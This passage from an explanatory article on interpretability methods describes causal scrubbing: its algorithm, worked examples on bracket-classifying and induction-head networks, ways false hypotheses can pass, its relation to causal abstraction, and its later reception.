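The average squared change also ranks the middle urn first, the 5% urn second and the 95% urn last. It predicts the reversal in Study 2b, where the 95% urn gave a black ball, with values of 0.259 for the 5% urn and 0.144 for the middle one. Across the five average ratings in the two studies, it correlates at .91 with people's judgments, compared with .99 for the effect size. This comparison slightly favors the effect size, because Quillien and Lucas chose s = 0.73 to suit that model. The ratings are strong evidence against the Shapley value of the win as a model of human judgment, but weaker evidence about how people combine the size of an effect with its variability.

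One game also isn't enough to show which score suits the analysis of a network. The effect size assigns a low score to a cause that almost never varies, which helps explain why people overlook oxygen when a forest burns. An attention head that does the same job on every prompt would score low for the same reason, even if the model could not work without it. Resampling would miss such a head under any of these scores, because every donor prompt supplies nearly the same activation. Finding it would require a different replacement, such as zero. For heads that do vary, the best score depends on the purpose. The average drop on one prompt estimates how much that answer depends on a head, while the total index estimates how much a head matters across a dataset, including its interactions. Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no rigorous way to prove one method of combining causal effects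 correct, and they judge their own measure partly by its usefulness for other tasks, such as finding circuits.

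## Causal scrubbing: replacing activations with ones the hypothesis calls equivalent

An ablation can show that a head matters without showing what the head computes. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests claims about what each part of a network computes. If a head only detects whether a prompt is about Italy, replacing its activation on one prompt about Italy with its activation on any other should not hurt the network's performance. A hypothesis about a whole network implies many such swaps. The experimenter makes all of them at once and measures whether the network still performs as well as before. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method.

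### The algorithm

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is the network, drawn as a graph of steps that feed into one another. The second is the proposed explanation, a simpler graph in which each step computes something a person can name, such as whether the sequence starts with an open bracket. The third matches each step of the explanation to the part of the network that carries that information, but doesn't specify how the part's activation encodes it. Any part of the network without a match counts as irrelevant.

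The procedure starts at the output and works back toward the input:

1. Draw an original input x from the dataset and keep its correct label.
2. For each relevant part that feeds into the output, draw a donor at random from the inputs that agree with x on the feature matched to that part.
3. For the irrelevant parts that feed into the output, draw one donor from the whole dataset and take all their activations from it.
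4. Treat each donor from step 2 as the original input for its own part, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into that part. Continue back to the network's input.
5. Compute the output from the assembled activations and record the loss against the label of x.
6. Repeat for many original inputs and average.

A part that feeds into two later parts gets a separate donor for each, as if the network had a separate copy of it on every path from input to output. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Ten layers of two parts each, where every part takes input from both parts of the layer before, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Chan and colleagues combined up to 51 inputs in a single run when testing one hypothesis.

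Chan and colleagues prove that this procedure makes the inputs as random as they can be while every step of the explanation still receives its usual combinations of values. They report the result as the fraction of loss recovered:

fraction recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss)/(shuffled loss − original loss).

The shuffled loss is the network's loss after the experimenter shuffles the labels among the inputs, which treats inputs and outputs as unrelated. A score of 1 means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that scrubbing raised it to the shuffled loss. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and Chan and colleagues recommend it only for comparing hypotheses.

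### Four bracket sequences

Suppose a dataset contains the four possible sequences of two brackets, all equally common, and a network classifies them as balanced or unbalanced. Only "()" is balanced. Head A is on if the sequence starts with an open bracket. Head B is on if the sequence has as many open brackets as closed ones. The network answers "balanced" only when both heads are on, so it is always right.

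A researcher proposes that the network uses only whether the sequence starts correctly. She matches this feature to head A and treats head B as irrelevant, which permits these swaps:

| Original input | Donors for head A | Donors for head B | Chance of answering "balanced" | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| |, (( | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (( |, (( | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| )( | )(, )) | Any | 0 | 0 |
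| )) | )(, )) | Any | 0 | 0 |

The average error rises from 0 to 0.25. If she shuffles the labels instead, a quarter of the answers and a quarter of the labels are "balanced", so an answer and its label disagree with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The hypothesis recovers 1 − 0.25/0.375, or a third of the loss.

She then adds that head B compares the two counts. For the original input, head A may now take its activation from (( and head B from )(. Neither donor is balanced, but both heads are on and the network still outputs "balanced". The output is also unchanged for every other original input, so the new hypothesis recovers the whole loss. The test is informative because donors are drawn separately for each branch. A single donor for both heads would have to match the original on both features, and in this dataset only the original does.

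### Results on brackets and repeated text

Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two heads each and correctly classifies 99.99% of the random sequences they used. A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of open and closed brackets and if, reading from the right, the open brackets never outnumber the closed ones. Earlier work on the same network had suggested that two heads output whether the first condition holds and a third head outputs whether the second does.

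Each score comes from 2,000 scrubbed runs. The original loss is 0.0003 and the shuffled loss is 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the running total | 0.52 | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, with details of how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As above, with details of how the running-total head gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% |
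| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% |

Adding the check on the first bracket halved the loss on balanced sequences, from 1.31 to 0.65. The improvement supports the researchers' view that the counting heads make this check. But Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have inferred from the first score of 88% alone that anything was missing.

According to the detailed account of the counting heads, they rely on a particular head in the first layer. When the experimenters replaced that head's activations on these paths with ones from random inputs, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. They regard the drop as evidence that the head matters, but most of the 88% evidently came from other parts of the hypothesis.

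They also studied induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and the model reads "Marie" again, an induction head raises the score for "Curie". In the simplest account, the head finds an earlier word whose preceding word matches the current one, then copies it. In a two-layer model, this hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss on text where induction is often useful.

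Redwood Research then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repetitions of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. The simple account described a real mechanism but left out much of the information these heads used.

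### Between keeping a value and replacing it

Let φ be the feature that a hypothesis assigns to one part of the network. The reference distribution for that part is

P(x′ given that φ(x′) = φ(x)).

If φ has a different value for every input, the only permitted donor is x itself, so the part keeps its actual activation. Any input can be the donor when φ is constant, and the draw is then an ordinary resample ablation. A Shapley coalition uses only these two extremes, while scrubbing also allows cases between them, where the part keeps one coarse feature and the rest of its activation varies. Redwood Research notes that an experimenter can ablate a single component by scrubbing the hypothesis that only this component is irrelevant.

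Conditional sampling in feature attribution also restricts which inputs can be donors, but it requires them to share the values of the kept features. In causal scrubbing, the researcher proposes a separate matching requirement for each branch.

The score also has a close relative among the measures of variance. Suppose that the loss is squared error and that the target is the network's own output, Y. The original loss is then zero. Let Y′ be the scrubbed output, and assume that the relevant and irrelevant information vary independently. Once we know the relevant information, Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the same distribution. Their average squared difference is therefore twice the variance that remains. Shuffling the targets gives twice the total variance, so

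fraction recovered = 1 − (remaining variance)/(total variance),

which is the share of the variance that the relevant information explains.

In the urn game, we can treat the two draws as the input and the result as the output. A hypothesis states which balls matter, and scrubbing redraws the others:

| Balls treated as relevant | Recovered, AND | Recovered, OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
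| Green only | 0.375 | 0.130 |
| Blue only | 0.063 | 0.783 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows give the first-order Sobol' indices, which equal the squared effect sizes at s = 0. Testing the "blue only" hypothesis also resample-ablates green, and the hypothesis's score is 1 minus green's total index. The same procedure therefore gives the first-order or the total index, depending on whether the researcher keeps or replaces one variable.

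### From a test to an attribution

Scrubbing scores a set of claims as a whole and does not divide the credit among them. To divide it, the experimenter would have to scrub a hypothesis for every subset of the claims and average the gain from adding each claim over all the orders in which the claims can be added. In the urn game, this would give the Shapley values of the variance.

Each subset needs its own scrub. At 2,000 runs per scrub, the 145 subsets in one random order of GPT-2 small's heads take 290,000 runs, and each run may involve many donors. Some subsets also make no sense, because a claim about what feeds into a head is empty if the hypothesis treats that head as irrelevant.

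The bracket experiments include every subset needed to compute Shapley values for two sets of details that Chan and colleagues added to a hypothesis with a loss of 0.30. The details about the counting heads raise the loss by 0.23 if they are added first and by 0.54 if they are added second. The details about the running-total head raise it by 0.38 if added first and by 0.69 if added second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.385 and 0.535, which add up to the full increase of 0.92. These values measure how much the inaccuracy of each set of details contributes to the extra loss, and most of it comes from the details about the running-total head.

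Chan and colleagues describe the losses as roughly additive, since 0.53 + 0.68 is close to 1.22. But both of those losses already include the 0.30 from the hypothesis they share. Counting it once gives 0.91, so the two inaccuracies together add about 0.31 more loss than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers also suggest comparing two runs that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed, to find which replacements do the most harm. The difference between the runs is a single marginal contribution, which takes less computation than averaging over every subset.

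### How far scrubbing resembles a judgment of sufficiency

In the necessity-sufficiency model, a person judges whether green was sufficient by imagining a round with a green ball and a fresh draw from the other box. Scrubbing the "green only" hypothesis in a round where the player drew green also keeps the ball green and redraws from the other box. The player then wins 40% of the time under AND and always wins under OR, which are the same values the model gives for sufficiency.

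The similarity ends when the experimenter averages over the dataset. Scrubbing doesn't single out one round as the actual event. It averages over all the original rounds, and nine in ten of them have a black ball instead of the green one. In those rounds, she keeps the black ball and checks whether the result still matches. Under OR, it often doesn't, because the result then depends on the blue ball. Drawing green is perfectly sufficient for a win, but knowing only whether the player drew green recovers just 0.130 of the loss.

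An experimenter could restore the resemblance by scrubbing only the round that happened. She would then learn whether the proposed information was enough for that one win, but not whether it explained the player's other results. Whether she scrubs one round or many, she doesn't test whether the information was necessary. A hypothesis that treats all information as relevant allows only harmless swaps, so it recovers 100% of the original performance however little it explains.

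### False hypotheses that pass

A wrong feature can score well if it correlates with the right one. Suppose a researcher studying the earlier network, which answers "Rome" whenever head A is on, claims that head A detects the feature that head B actually detects. The two heads are in the same state on 90% of prompts, so donors that match on B's feature usually give A the right state too, and the hypothesis recovers 64% of the loss. Redwood Research lists this problem among the method's limitations. If two features always coincide in the dataset, scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

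Errors can also cancel. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. It correctly gave worse scores to hypotheses that were more wrong about the order in which a program added four digits. But it accepted a false hypothesis about a program that added a list of numbers and then mistakenly added 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, and the hypothesis treated it as irrelevant.

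The program's error is always 2. In half of the scrubbed runs, the last number stays the same, and so does the error. In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the mistake and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. A false hypothesis also passed for a program that returned the first of two binary digits when the correct answer depended on both. The hypothesis was that the program returned the second digit. However, shuffled labels gave the same error in that case, so the task could not separate good hypotheses from bad ones.

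Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs and being careful with networks that perform poorly. Comparing the scrubbed output with the program's output would also expose the first error, because the two differ by 2 in half of the runs. In the discussion below the article, a defender of the average loss replied that researchers often want to explain average performance. A stricter comparison would also require them to explain random noise that doesn't affect average performance.

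The same defender proposed treating a scrub as one strong prediction of the hypothesis. Since a false hypothesis can make a true prediction, a good score would not establish the hypothesis, though a bad one would count against it. Another proposal was to look for the permitted swaps that do the most damage instead of swapping at random. In the addition example, always replacing −1 with 1 would reveal the mistake. But as Scheurer and colleagues noted in reply, the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

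More detailed hypotheses sometimes score better for the wrong reasons. In the bracket experiments, splitting the running-total head's inputs further raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Chan and colleagues concluded that the gain was unjustified. When two sources of noise always move together and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Drawing them from separate donors reduces that variance to 2, so noise can harm the scrubbed network's performance less than the real network's.

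A hypothesis can also pass by leaving out a mechanism. Some heads suppress a rule of thumb when it would give the wrong answer. If the rule works on every example in the dataset, those heads only hurt performance, and scrubbing them makes the rule look more important than it is. Redwood Research's remedy for both problems is to let an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever doing so changes the result most, so the hypothesis has to include every mechanism that matters.

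The level of detail in a hypothesis can also cause misunderstanding. A hypothesis that one part of a network sorts a list will pass whether that part uses quicksort or mergesort, because scrubbing tests only what the part as a whole computes. A commenter replying to Scheurer and colleagues pointed out that a hypothesis listing quicksort's separate steps would fail on a network that used mergesort.

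Requiring donors to match exactly also causes practical problems. If a component represents a continuous quantity, there may be no other input with the same value. Redwood Research experimented with a generalized version in which the hypothesis gives each swap its own probability, so that close matches could count, but some conceptual problems remained unsolved, including how to combine two hypotheses.

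### Scrubbing as causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues describe scrubbing as a recursive interchange intervention. An ordinary circuit test replaces values only on connections outside the proposed circuit, while scrubbing also replaces values inside it. The replacement values outside the circuit can come from any input, but those inside must come from inputs that match the original on the proposed feature.

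They also note that scrubbing omits part of a full test of causal abstraction, in which the researcher intervenes on both the explanation and the network and checks that they respond in the same way. In the two-bracket example, she could start with (( and give head B its activation from )(. According to the explanation, the answer should change to "balanced", and so should the network's output. Scrubbing never makes this swap when the hypothesis treats head B as relevant, because )( has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and (( does not.

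Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to determine which donors are permissible. Geiger and colleagues therefore represent the procedure with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether scrubbing has taken place. If the behavior persists when the switch is on, the hypothesis preserves enough information for it, but the test does not show that each step of the hypothesis corresponds to a step in the network.

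Neither causal scrubbing nor the test of causal abstraction is always stricter than the other. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that each approach they studied accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Scrubbing can mix more inputs in one run because it gives every path its own copy of a component, while the test of causal abstraction can check changes that scrubbing does not allow.

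### What came of the method

Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, wrote in a later review under Redwood Research's post that the method's negative early results had led the team to stop working on interpretability within months. He still considered the measure the most reasonable one available. But he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, and he recommended judging work on a network's internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. In another comment, one of the authors admitted to having wrongly thought the percentage scores had a clear meaning. Scores far below 95% showed that the explanations were incomplete, but not whether they were too incomplete to be useful.

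Shlegeris said causal scrubbing had led to little follow-up work partly because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. Others replied that it had worked well on small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, where a hand-built version of the test supported the published explanation. Scrubbing also helped inspire ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by removing connections whose replacement barely changes the result. ACDC can propose a circuit, which scrubbing can then test.

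According to Kousar and Zia, scrubbing made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to check a circuit. It reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior, and that few circuits are simultaneously small, necessary and sufficient. A score such as 72% is therefore typical, although studies measure explained behavior differently.

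Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses how certain such scores are. The paper treats the score of an intervention test as an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, both of which the researcher must state. Its simplest interval for a score between 0 and 1 is the sample average plus or minus √[log(2/δ)/(2n)], where n is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The first two bracket hypotheses left the network with accuracies of 88% and 91%, so their intervals overlap by this cautious standard, although their losses clearly differ.

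That interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid if the researcher watches the results and stops early, and a way to concentrate runs on likely failures without changing the average being estimated. A version that adapts to the observed variance reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

In one of Asiaee's examples, the experimenter swaps each variable of an explanation with probability p. A good score at p = 0.1 supports a claim about mild changes, while p = 0.5 tests much more severe ones. Causal scrubbing has no such setting, because in every run it makes every kind of swap the hypothesis permits.
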